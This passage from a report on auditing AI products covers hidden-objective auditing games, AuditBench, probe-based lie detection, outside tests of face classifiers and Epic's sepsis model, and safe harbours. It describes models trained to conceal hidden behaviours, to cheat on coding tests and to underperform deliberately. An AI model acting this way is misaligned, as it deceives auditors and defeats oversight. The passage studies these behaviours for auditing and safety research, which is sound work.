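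This result supports deeper access, but it rests on one model and one unsuccessful team. It also doesn't separate the effect of access to the weights from the effect of access to the training data. If the data revealed the objective, a developer could have helped the auditors just as much by letting them search the data without sharing the weights.

Sheshadri and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, made the game repeatable by using an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flattered every user, some invented citations, and some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. They then trained the models not to admit their hidden behaviours. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then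 made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

With an ordinary chat interface the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box, and each used another AI model to write many varied prompts:

- making the target continue raw text, without the usual chat format (58.0%);
- making it write what a user might say (53.2%);
- making it finish an answer that someone else had begun (51.6%).

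Tools that read or altered the model's internal workings did less well. On the models easiest to audit, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training in concealment, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. The hardest models to audit combined that training with behaviour learned from example conversations, and no tool of any kind beat plain chat on them by more than 2.1 points.

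The agent was part of the problem. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the known tests. An internal tool correctly identified features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. In other cases a tool made models report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on them. A human expert or a better agent might learn more from the same internal access.

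The black-box results are also less encouraging for outside critics than they look, because even the plain-chat agent could write the model's standing instructions, which users of a companion app normally cannot do. The three best tools require more control over how text reaches the model. A centre with an ordinary account would have less access than any auditor in this experiment. But it could check audit methods using the models, agent and training data that Sheshadri and colleagues released.

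### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues studied to what extent more test data or computing power can make up for limited access. The auditor in their experiments is a "probe", a small neural network that receives whatever an auditor would be allowed to see and gives the audit's answer. They trained probes on cases with known answers and tested them on new cases, repeating this for every combination of access, number of queries and probe size. The experiments covered three tasks.

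| | Estimating a fairness gap | Catching a swapped answer | Detecting a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Access, from least to most | Yes-or-no prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | Yes-or-no prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | Text of the reply, word probabilities, then six hidden layers |
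| Amount of test data | Between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate | Up to 1,400 queries to each model | From 100 to 3,000 conversations with each model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| Measure of success | Average error of the estimate | AUROC | AUROC |

A hidden layer is an intermediate stage of the model's calculation. Each level of access in the table includes the levels before it. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen dishonest case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

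In the fairness task, the probe estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups. More queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, as long as the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, and deeper access by only 1 to 3. The small effect of access makes sense because a fairness gap is a property of a model's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough outputs has the necessary information.

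In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Probes given only the yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the one nearest the input added another 0.05. Queries beyond about 100 per model helped little.

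How much access matters here depends on how carefully the developer cheats. Goyal and colleagues made the swap hard to spot by choosing a replacement input for which the model gave the opposite answer with similar confidence. When they instead used the nearest input with the opposite answer, the raw score alone was enough to detect the swap almost perfectly.

In the lie-detection task, the probes were given answers to true-or-false questions from large language models instructed either to be truthful or to deceive. Access to one hidden layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of conversations from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 for probes without access to hidden layers and about 0.06 for probes with it. Larger probes helped little.

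Goyal and colleagues use level curves to show when one resource can replace another. A level curve joins all the combinations of resources that give the same audit quality, as a contour line on a map joins points of equal height. Where the curve slopes, an auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of another. Where it runs parallel to a resource's axis, adding more of that resource does not change audit quality.

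In their tests on Mistral, the largest probe reached an average AUROC of 0.88 with either 3,000 conversations plus word probabilities or 180 conversations plus one hidden layer. An auditor without the hidden layer could reach the same quality with about 17 times as many conversations. For Qwen, extra conversations did not make up for the missing hidden layer within the range tested, since 100 conversations with one hidden layer scored 0.98 and 3,000 without it scored 0.88. A law that set one level of access for all lie-detection audits would suit one of these models better than the other.

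### How far the simulated auditors resemble real ones

The first two tasks used artificial data and tiny models with five inputs, which are very different from a hospital assistant. The auditors are also unrealistic because they learned from more than a thousand models whose correct answers the researchers knew, whereas someone auditing a single product has one system and no known answers to learn from. Goyal and colleagues intend the method for researchers looking for general patterns and do not suggest that auditors copy it.

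The finding that computing power matters for fairness is probably a product of this set-up. The probe had to learn from examples how to turn a collection of queries into a fairness gap. A human auditor already knows how to do this, and can use a laptop to calculate the selection rate for each group and subtract one from the other.

The results of the lie-detection task may exaggerate the value of internal access. The probe was not given the instruction to deceive, but the language model was, and its hidden layers may have retained traces of it. The probe could therefore have been detecting the instruction rather than the lie. Its weaker performance on other kinds of lie supports this suspicion. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training but 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, in which models chose the wrong answer to a multiple-choice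 question from a user with harmful intentions, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. On average, probes with hidden-layer access did slightly worse on new kinds of lie when they were trained on more conversations.

Real auditors would constantly encounter new kinds of lies. An internal lie detector might still help them choose which conversations to read, but a clean result would not justify certifying a product as honest.

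"Compute" in this study also means the size of the probe, which is only part of the computing an audit needs. Someone has to run the audited model as well. For the main lie-detection data, this took only 2.4 hours of graphics-processor time across all four models, on expensive processors with 80 gigabytes of memory. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, then did about as well as the best probes. If a centre can obtain a model's weights, a general shortage of computing power at its university need not prevent an audit of this size.

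### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, had argued for deeper access before most of these experiments. They give several reasons:

- A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so the auditor must guess which ones matter and can miss failures that appear only in unusual cases.
- The auditor cannot test a product's filters separately from the model behind them.
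- A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions and leave the underlying fault in place.
- A failure seen from outside gives few clues to its cause, which makes it harder to repair.

With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input are most likely to make the model fail, or retrain the model slightly to test for dangerous knowledge that its usual refusals hide. Casper and colleagues also give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. An auditor without white-box access can only collect conversations and look for bias. With it, the auditor could check whether the model represents the user's politics at all. If it does not, that is better evidence against this kind of bias than a large number of harmless conversations.

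The experiments partly support giving auditors deeper access. Outputs alone were useless for catching swapped answers, and the team without deeper access lost the 2025 auditing game. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. But deeper access barely improved the fairness estimates, and the best black-box tools in AuditBench beat every internal tool.

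These results conflict less than they seem to, because Casper and colleagues describe what access makes possible, while Sheshadri and colleagues measured what one AI agent achieved with the tools available. An auditor with white-box access can still use every black-box method, so the extra access should not hurt an auditor who knows when to ignore it. But if internal tools often fail to help, a university should not give up its right to publish in exchange for them without first asking which fault it hopes to find and whether the tool has found such faults before.

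Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, more modestly consider black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives direct evidence about the system, and leave open when an auditor needs more. Cen's later experiments with Goyal and Ho suggest that this depends on the question the auditor is asking and sometimes on the model. Calling black-box audits "insufficient" is therefore too strong in general, though it is right for an auditor who has to rule out deliberate deception by the developer.

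For products built on someone else's model, "outside-the-box access" may be the most important part of Casper and colleagues' argument and the part these experiments tested least. The term covers documents, source code, training data, details of how a company uses the system, and the results of its internal tests. A hospital vendor's standing instructions, filters and logs belong in this category. Goyal and colleagues did not vary this access, and the auditing game included training data only together with the weights. An auditor of the hospital assistant would probably learn more from six months of logs than from the model's hidden layers, though nobody has tested this.

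Casper and colleagues also suggest how companies could give access without risking leaks. Auditors could work in a secure room at the company, under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. Or they could send their analyses to run on the company's computers, which would suit a centre with few of its own. But the company would then control a resource the audit depends on, which Adan and colleagues count against an evaluator's independence.

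### A fairness audit on a small budget

A centre with little money and an ordinary account can still do useful work if it picks a question that outputs can answer. Suppose it wants to know whether a hiring screener selects applicants from two groups at different rates. Goyal and colleagues use a standard measure called the demographic parity gap:

Δ = | E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0] |

Here x is an application, A is the applicant's group, and f(x) is 1 if the system selects the application and 0 if it does not. E means the average, so each term is one group's selection rate. The outer bars mean only the size of the difference counts. If the system selects 50% of one group and 40% of the other, the gap is 10 percentage points.

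The centre sees only a sample of decisions, so its estimate will be off by some amount. The standard error gives the typical size of that chance error. For two independent groups with selection rates p₁ and p₀ and sample sizes n₁ and n₀, it is:

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ ]

With 100 applications per group, the standard error is √(0.25/100 + 0.24/100) = 0.07, or 7 percentage points. If the centre observes a gap of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 24. The centre cannot rule out that the screener treats the groups equally, or that the true gap is more than twice the observed one. To make its estimate five times as precise, the centre needs 25 times as many applications. With 2,500 per group, the standard error falls to 1.4 points and the interval narrows to about 7 to 13.

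Small samples can also make a fair system look unfair, because the formula ignores the direction of the difference. If a screener selects 45% of both groups, tests with 100 applications per group will show an average gap of 5 to 6 points by chance alone. A centre that publishes the gap without the range could accuse a vendor of discrimination because of random variation.

The larger test needs 5,000 applications but no access to hidden layers and hardly any computing power. Most of the money would go on making the applications realistic. The result holds only for the mix of applicants the centre submits, and the real applications belong to employers. A cheaper design is to submit each CV twice and change only the name. The two results will usually be similar, so chance differences between CVs matter less and the centre needs fewer CVs. But this design tests only the effect of the name, so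 it would miss a screener that marks down applicants from colleges where one group is more likely to have studied.

The same approach works for other faults that are visible in outputs, such as wrong answers to medical questions or dangerous advice from a companion chatbot. Rare faults take more testing to find. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000, a centre needs about 3,000 independent conversations for a 95% chance of seeing such advice at least once.

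An auditor who uses an ordinary account also has an advantage over an invited one, because the vendor may not know who is testing and would need to know in order to give auditors specially prepared answers. The engineering colleges in Gujarat arrived unannounced for the same reason. However, a vendor would easily notice five thousand similar applications in one week. The centre could spread them over several months, but by then the vendor might have changed the model.

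## What academics have found by testing AI products from outside

Academics were testing commercial AI without an invitation well before chatbots became common. In two of the best-known cases, researchers later checked what the companies had changed. Those cases are useful even though neither product ran on a foundation model. Newer products are harder to test, and their makers can block testers by closing their accounts.

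### Face classifiers from three companies

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. They built a new test set from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, because existing sets contained mostly lighter-skinned people. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Gebru worked at Microsoft, one of the companies tested.

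The companies received a copy of the paper with their names removed in December 2017, about seven weeks before the results became public. IBM released a new version in 66 days, and Microsoft and Megvii in about 190. A follow-up audit published in 2019 ran the same portraits through the new versions. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Megvii and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM.

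IBM had reported a new error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but the follow-up measured 17%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence.

The follow-up also tested two companies that the original audit had left out. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and software from Kairos, a smaller firm, misclassified 22.5%. Companies seem to fix the faults an auditor publicly blames them for, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too. The fixes may also have been limited to the task that was audited. A later US government test of 189 algorithms covered a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. It found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

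### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a model in 2018 that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. The AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

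Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what to measure. The Michigan team excluded scores that came after a doctor had stepped in, since an alert is of little use by then. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team thought imprecise. Epic could defend its figures using that definition, but the defence is weak because hospitals buy the model to detect illness rather than to predict billing codes.

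Michigan's result was only one of several from outside tests of the same model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. Hospitals train it on their own patients' data, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. These changes address outsiders' criticisms, which suggests that the studies influenced Epic. However, Epic may have been planning a new version anyway.

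*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same patients in four US health systems. Andrew Wong had also worked on the 2021 study. The new version did better at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This time the vendor's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were about right.

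| Version 2 of Epic's model | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Even the better version raises many false alarms. At Michigan, about seven of every eight patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count came back, so the accuracy figures don't cover them.

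The cut-off scores show why one hospital can't rely on another's audit. Michigan needs a cut-off of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would catch fewer if it copied Emory's cut-off of 37. Michigan also had the lowest AUROC of the four. Its patients may be harder to predict. If so, the old version worked better at many other hospitals than the 2021 study suggested.

These researchers were outside Epic, but their hospitals had bought its product, so they had all the scores and knew what later happened to the patients. Although being a customer can bias a university's judgement, it also gave these researchers evidence that someone with an ordinary account could not have collected.

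By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but nobody had published an outside test of it across several health systems. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version, four years after the Michigan study.

### Chatbots and image generators

A gender classifier has two possible answers, and hospital records soon show whether a sepsis warning was right. But a chatbot can produce almost any text, so the tester has to choose what to ask and decide what counts as a failure.

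The tester also has to choose how to access the system. Buolamwini and Gebru posed as developers and used the companies' APIs, the interfaces other software uses to call a model. With a foundation model, this method tests something close to the bare model, without the vendor's instructions and filters.

Testing a finished app covers its filters and interface as well as the model. But *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that when an app gives no answer, the tester may not know which of these was responsible. That may not matter to a buyer, but it matters to whoever has to repair the product, since a vendor can change its own filter but usually not the model.

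Academics have found many faults in models that are already on the market. Longpre and colleagues list safeguards that fail in less common languages, strings of text that defeat them, and ways to remove them through a company's own retraining service. One working example proves that a safeguard can fail, but it does not show a hospital or a parent how often the safeguard will fail in ordinary use.

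This research covered the market unevenly. In early 2024, most of it concerned Meta's Llama models, which researchers could download and test without risking the loss of an account, and OpenAI's models, which were popular and whose usage rules the company enforced fairly loosely. A product may therefore have no published faults because nobody has tested it.

An artist's independent evaluation of the image generator Midjourney went very differently from the audit of the face classifiers. It found that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". The company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation, and in its updated terms it threatened to pursue people whose knowing copyright infringement cost it money. This account comes from one side, since Reid Southen co-wrote both the evaluation and the safe-harbour paper that describes it.

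### Scoring what companies disclose

Academics can also assess a company by reading what it publishes. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a team from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT scored 13 model developers on 100 yes-or-no questions, each worth one point (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). This was the index's third edition since 2023.

The researchers asked 23 companies to take part. Seven wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents. Two researchers scored each answer separately, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 answers and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its scores and had a week to give a first response. During these exchanges, companies corrected, clarified or added to what they had disclosed, and the average score rose by almost 10 points.

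For the six companies that sent no report, the team also had an AI agent search the same kinds of public sources. For each company, the agent found relevant material that the team had missed on an average of 13 questions, and missed material that the team had found on an average of 8. Its results also included irrelevant material that only an expert could filter out. Even a careful team will evidently overlook things if it works only from public documents.

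The average final score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and Midjourney and xAI scored 14.

| Part of the Index | Points available | Average score | A notable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the model, including data and computing power | 34 | 9.2 | Only IBM names the sources of its licensed data |
| The model, including its abilities, risks and release | 30 | 13.8 | No company adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with its tests |
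| Use of the model, including policies and monitoring | 36 | 17.8 | No company gives detailed figures on how much people use its main model |

The most worrying results for someone auditing a downstream product concern the developers' own tests. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat them. Only IBM did so for its risk tests. Vendors that build on these models therefore have to take most of the developers' results on trust.

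Vendors have some choice in how much they disclose. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the model's risks. But Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses, and it scored only 39.

The average fell from 58 in 2024, but the two years' scores are not directly comparable because 55 of the 100 questions were new, only 9 were unchanged, and the team had deliberately made several others stricter. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

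Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the share of contacted companies that submitted reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. One company that declined said it was not an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The drop matters because much of the Index's influence has come through those reports. In 2024, companies used them to publish previously unreleased information on about 17 questions each.

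A company can score high even if its product is unsafe or the information it published is false. The team also gave some points to companies that said they lacked the information and named the supplier that held it. Academics who do this work may also have ties to the companies they score. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, although the paper states that the scores were final by then and that a colleague reviewed his contributions.

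The Index at least shows that academics can repeat an assessment. The team has had to deal with new models and companies in each edition, and the third took a year.

### What an outside tester cannot see

Unlike Michigan's researchers, who knew which version of the sepsis model they were testing, people who test chatbots often don't know the version. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, reviewed six developers and found that most were not open enough about model versions, or about the filters and other components around the model, for researchers to reproduce each other's results. By 2025, all 13 companies in the Transparency Index published change logs, but six, including Amazon and Meta, had no published policy on how they number and retire versions. A developer's log also leaves out any changes the vendor makes to its own instructions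 to the model.

Choosing realistic prompts is harder still. Michigan researchers tested Epic's model on their own hospital's patients, but an outsider testing a companion chatbot has to guess what lonely teenagers type into it. If 5% of a researcher's prompts produce dangerous advice, the rate in real use could be much lower or higher.

In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen found that none of the six developers shared any information about how people used their models. Anthropic has since published an analysis of a million Claude conversations, but it doesn't show how people use a companion app built on Claude. Harrington and Vermeulen suggest asking users to contribute their own data. Volunteers are unlikely to be typical users, and people are probably least willing to share their most troubling conversations, but real conversations would still be a better guide than invented ones.

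Access to logs would solve much of this problem, and a university invited to do an audit can ask for them in its contract. An uninvited tester has no similar right to them, although EU law gives vetted researchers a way to get some data from the largest platforms.

No general rule requires academics to let a company reply before publication. Buolamwini and Gebru gave notice anyway, and so did the Transparency Index, where companies' replies changed the scores considerably. Outsiders who skip this step are more likely to publish a mistake that the company could have quickly corrected. But giving notice also reveals the test questions to the company, which may then fix only those answers.

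No one has to repeat a test, either. More than three years passed between the release of Epic's second version and the four-site test, but neither Epic nor the universities had broken any obligation, since they hadn't promised a test. A buyer who needs a current answer cannot count on an academic having produced it.

### Account bans and lawsuits

Testing a product for dangerous behaviour usually means trying to provoke that behaviour, which most companies' terms of service forbid. Longpre and colleagues know of good-faith researchers who lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Replacing a paid account can cost hundreds of dollars, and some companies also block the researcher's credit card and email address. A laboratory may need the same account for all its other work, so one risky test could halt several projects.

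A company could also sue. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows companies to sue people who use a computer system without permission or beyond the permission they have, and part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers people who get around technical protections on copyrighted material. Companies have used the computer fraud law against security researchers. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI alleged in its defence that the newspaper's testing of its model amounted to hacking.

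It is hard to know how much research these risks prevent. Longpre and colleagues describe peers who delayed publishing, shared findings only with friends or chose less risky topics, such as text instead of images. Their evidence comes from informal conversations among people who chose to do safety research. As they acknowledge, it leaves out anyone who was put off altogether, so the effect could be larger than they describe.

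They propose a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a company promises not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure rules. Under the technical one, it makes reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts and offers a transparent appeal if it does. In return, researchers report flaws promptly, stay away from other people's data and keep details of the flaws confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

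One objection is that criminals would also call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on what people did, not who they were. Anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would have no protection when the case was examined. They therefore insist that the company must not be the only judge of good faith. This answer is reasonable, but researchers would not be sure they were covered until after the test, and a university with its own lawyers can accept that uncertainty more easily than a volunteer can.

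They also suggest that universities and nonprofits decide which researchers get protected accounts. The University of Michigan already acts as a go-between for researchers who want Meta's social media data. A university that did this for AI products would help other auditors without judging any product itself. However, it would be responsible for misuse by the people it approved, and a company could still control who gets access by accepting only friendly universities as partners.

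A company can give up its right to sue, but it cannot stop a prosecutor, and some tests, such as trying to make an image generator produce illegal pictures, may themselves be crimes. Researchers testing a product built on another company's model, such as a companion chatbot, may need protection from both the app's vendor and the model's developer. The proposal addresses this only in part, by having companies that agree to it publicly confirm a researcher's good faith if someone else sues.

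### Whom to tell about a flaw

When researchers find a security hole in ordinary software, they usually tell the maker privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. With AI products, it is often unclear who the maker is. In Stanford HAI's workshop report *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), the researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how a flaw in a model's API affects the developer and every company that has built on it. Someone who finds that the hospital assistant invents drug doses might have to warn the vendor, the model's developer and many other vendors whose names only the developer knows.

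At the same workshop, Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face presented a scheme called coordinated flaw disclosure, which adapts the software practice to AI. Developers would publish fuller descriptions of their models, automated checks would help verify reported flaws, and an adjudication process would handle disputes. The range of reportable flaws would grow as people found new uses for a model.

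Adjudication is probably the most important addition, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot's reply to a grieving user is a flaw at all, much as Epic and Michigan disagreed about what counts as sepsis. Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, told the workshop that finding flaws in AI is much like finding them in other software, but that is true only of clear flaws such as a leaked password. The 90-day wait also suits some AI flaws badly. It keeps attackers from learning about a security hole early, but if a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, it leaves users unwarned for three months.

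A university could run such a scheme. Carnegie Mellon University already has a team that responds to AI security incidents. One of its directors, Lauren McIlvenny, told the workshop that a flaw can be anywhere in a system, including the software around the model. She called for better coordination between the people who find flaws and those who can fix them.

### What companies have adopted

OpenAI was the first developer to respond to the safe-harbour proposal. After seeing a draft, it extended its existing protection for security researchers to "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues found the scope somewhat unclear. The word "academic" may make the protection more useful to universities than to journalists or advocacy groups. At that time, Anthropic and Meta protected only security research and made the final decision on who was acting in good faith. Later in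 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen still thought that developers' safe harbours might be too weak to stop legal risk from discouraging research.

Only five of the 13 companies in the 2025 Transparency Index (Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and Writer) disclosed that they give outside researchers free credits to use their models.

The same edition was the first to include a question on safe harbours, one of seven on how companies monitor their models after release. The others cover topics such as rewards for finding flaws, rules for reporting them and the disclosure of incidents. The safe-harbour question covers only whether a company discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith testers, so a company can earn the point even if its policy doesn't protect them. Across the seven questions, IBM scored 100%, OpenAI 71%, Anthropic 57% and Google 43%. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored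 zero.

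## Cases in which universities audited by invitation or official appointment

Invited auditors avoid most of the legal risk that outside testers face, and they often get access to source code and internal records. In return, the host usually has some say in what they investigate and report. Few universities have audited AI products on these terms, so it helps to look at two older cases from outside AI and three 2026 reviews by METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI models. Another nonprofit, Redwood Research, helped with one of the reviews.

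These cases are not a representative sample. Companies advertise the reviews they pass, and when talks break down over contract terms, there is no report to find. People are also more likely to remember tests that uncover wrongdoing, such as the emissions tests that led regulators to Volkswagen's fraud, than tests that find nothing.

| Case | Who asked | Who paid | Access | Control over publication |
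|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern University on pymetrics, 2020 | The company | The company, through the university | Source code and data | A contract covered the company's intellectual property, and the team published a lightly redacted report |
| University of California on voting machines, 2007 | California's Secretary of State | The state, by contract | Machines, source code and manuals | The state published, but withheld details that would help attackers |
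| West Virginia University on diesel cars, 2013 | A transport nonprofit | The nonprofit | Three cars, on the road and in a laboratory | The researchers and the nonprofit, with no say for the carmakers |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's agents, August 2026 | OpenAI | No fee, but about $400,000 in free model use | Messages, transcripts and staff | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| METR on Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | Anthropic | No fee, under METR's standard policy | The internal report only | Anthropic could redact or veto |

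### Northeastern University and pymetrics

Pymetrics was a start-up that had job applicants play short computer games and used machine learning to recommend candidates to employers. Its software did not run on a foundation model. The company said that it tested every model for bias before an employer used it, and retrained any model that failed. In 2020 it hired Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, whose team spent three months on the audit, according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022).

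The company's claim rested on the four-fifths rule, a test from US federal guidelines on hiring. To pass, a screener must select the least successful group at least 80% as often as the most successful one:

lowest selection rate ÷ highest selection rate ≥ 0.8

A screener that selects 50% of one group and 40% of another scores exactly 0.8 and passes, despite a gap of 10 percentage points. If it selects 50% and 38%, it scores 0.76 and fails.

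In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues checked whether the source code did what the company claimed, and concluded that it did. This was a compliance audit in the strict sense, and it was useful because no outsider could have confirmed the claim without the code. But its scope was narrow, since a model can satisfy the four-fifths rule, as a lottery would given enough applicants, and still be useless at predicting who will do a job well. Critics of algorithm audits often complain that developers settle the list of concerns in advance and limit it to bias between legally protected groups, and the pymetrics audit fits that description.

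The terms of the Pymetrics audit were unusually open. The team's web page, *Algorithm Audits*, provides the redacted final report and the agreements that Wilson and the university signed before the work began. Pymetrics did not know beforehand which tests the team would run, so it could not prepare for them. HireVue's audit by the consultancy ORCAA was far more closed, since readers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the results. The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms?* (2021) reports that many people accused HireVue of using that narrow audit as a PR stunt.

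Two of the terms would cause trouble if other universities copied them. The first is a non-compete agreement, which Wilson had to sign before seeing the code and which barred him from taking a job with any competitor of pymetrics. This protects trade secrets and barely restricts a tenured professor, but a broader version that also covered consulting or sponsored research could stop one of the few qualified academics from ever auditing a rival product.

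Northeastern University's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement* with pymetrics gives its purpose as "fundamental scientific research for the advancement of science". Using such an agreement for an audit is convenient because universities have the forms ready. But a company that sponsors research expects new knowledge, whereas an audit produces an opinion that job applicants and employers, who are not parties to the contract, may rely on.

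Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues' *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* presented the audit at an academic conference in 2021. Four of the eight co-authors worked at Northeastern and four at pymetrics, including its chief executive, Frida Polli. Scientists often write papers with industrial partners, and the paper disclosed these affiliations. Still, an accountant who co-wrote an article about a client's accounts with the client's chief executive would have trouble claiming independence. Nothing suggests that the findings were wrong, but the paper did not give readers assurance from people independent of the company.

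Polli of pymetrics cited the Northeastern audit in Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, while welcoming New York City's planned law on hiring tools. When that law took effect, a commercial firm, BABL AI, did the audit it required. *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) covers the pymetrics platform, and BABL AI audited the platform again in July 2025, by then under the name of another company, Harver. BABL AI's documents look much more like an accountant's work than the Northeastern audit does. They set out the responsibilities of the company and the auditor, and include a statement on independence, an opinion and a list of what was out of scope.

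Researchers at Northeastern worked out how to examine the code and published the method, and a firm then took over the repeat audits. This single case can't show that academics generally audit once and move on.

Other vendors bought quite different services under the name "audit". HR Brew reports that HireVue hired consultancies to assess bias and validity, while Humanly, a chatbot maker, had an outside vendor look for problematic language. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined the early hiring audits and the incentives behind them, and argues that without meaningful standards, algorithms are not guaranteed to make hiring fairer. Those standards would still be missing if a university put its name on the report.

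### Assessments by Z-Inspection

Z-Inspection is a method for assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy, and also the name of the international network of mostly academic volunteers who use it. Roberto Zicari, a computer scientist, leads the network. Its best-documented assessments are of older kinds of machine learning, not products that generate text.

In one of them, the network examined software that monitored emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. The city's emergency medical service took part and supplied the evidence. Doctors, lawyers, ethicists and computer scientists discussed whether the system met the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI. A randomised trial had already found that the alerts did not significantly improve dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrest. The team looked at why, including whether dispatchers would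 trust an alert without an explanation.

Testing the model alone would never reveal this kind of question about a product in use, and an auditor of the hospital assistant should ask something similar. However, the process ends in recommendations to the system's owner rather than a pass or fail, and it depends on the owner wanting the advice.

### California's voting machines

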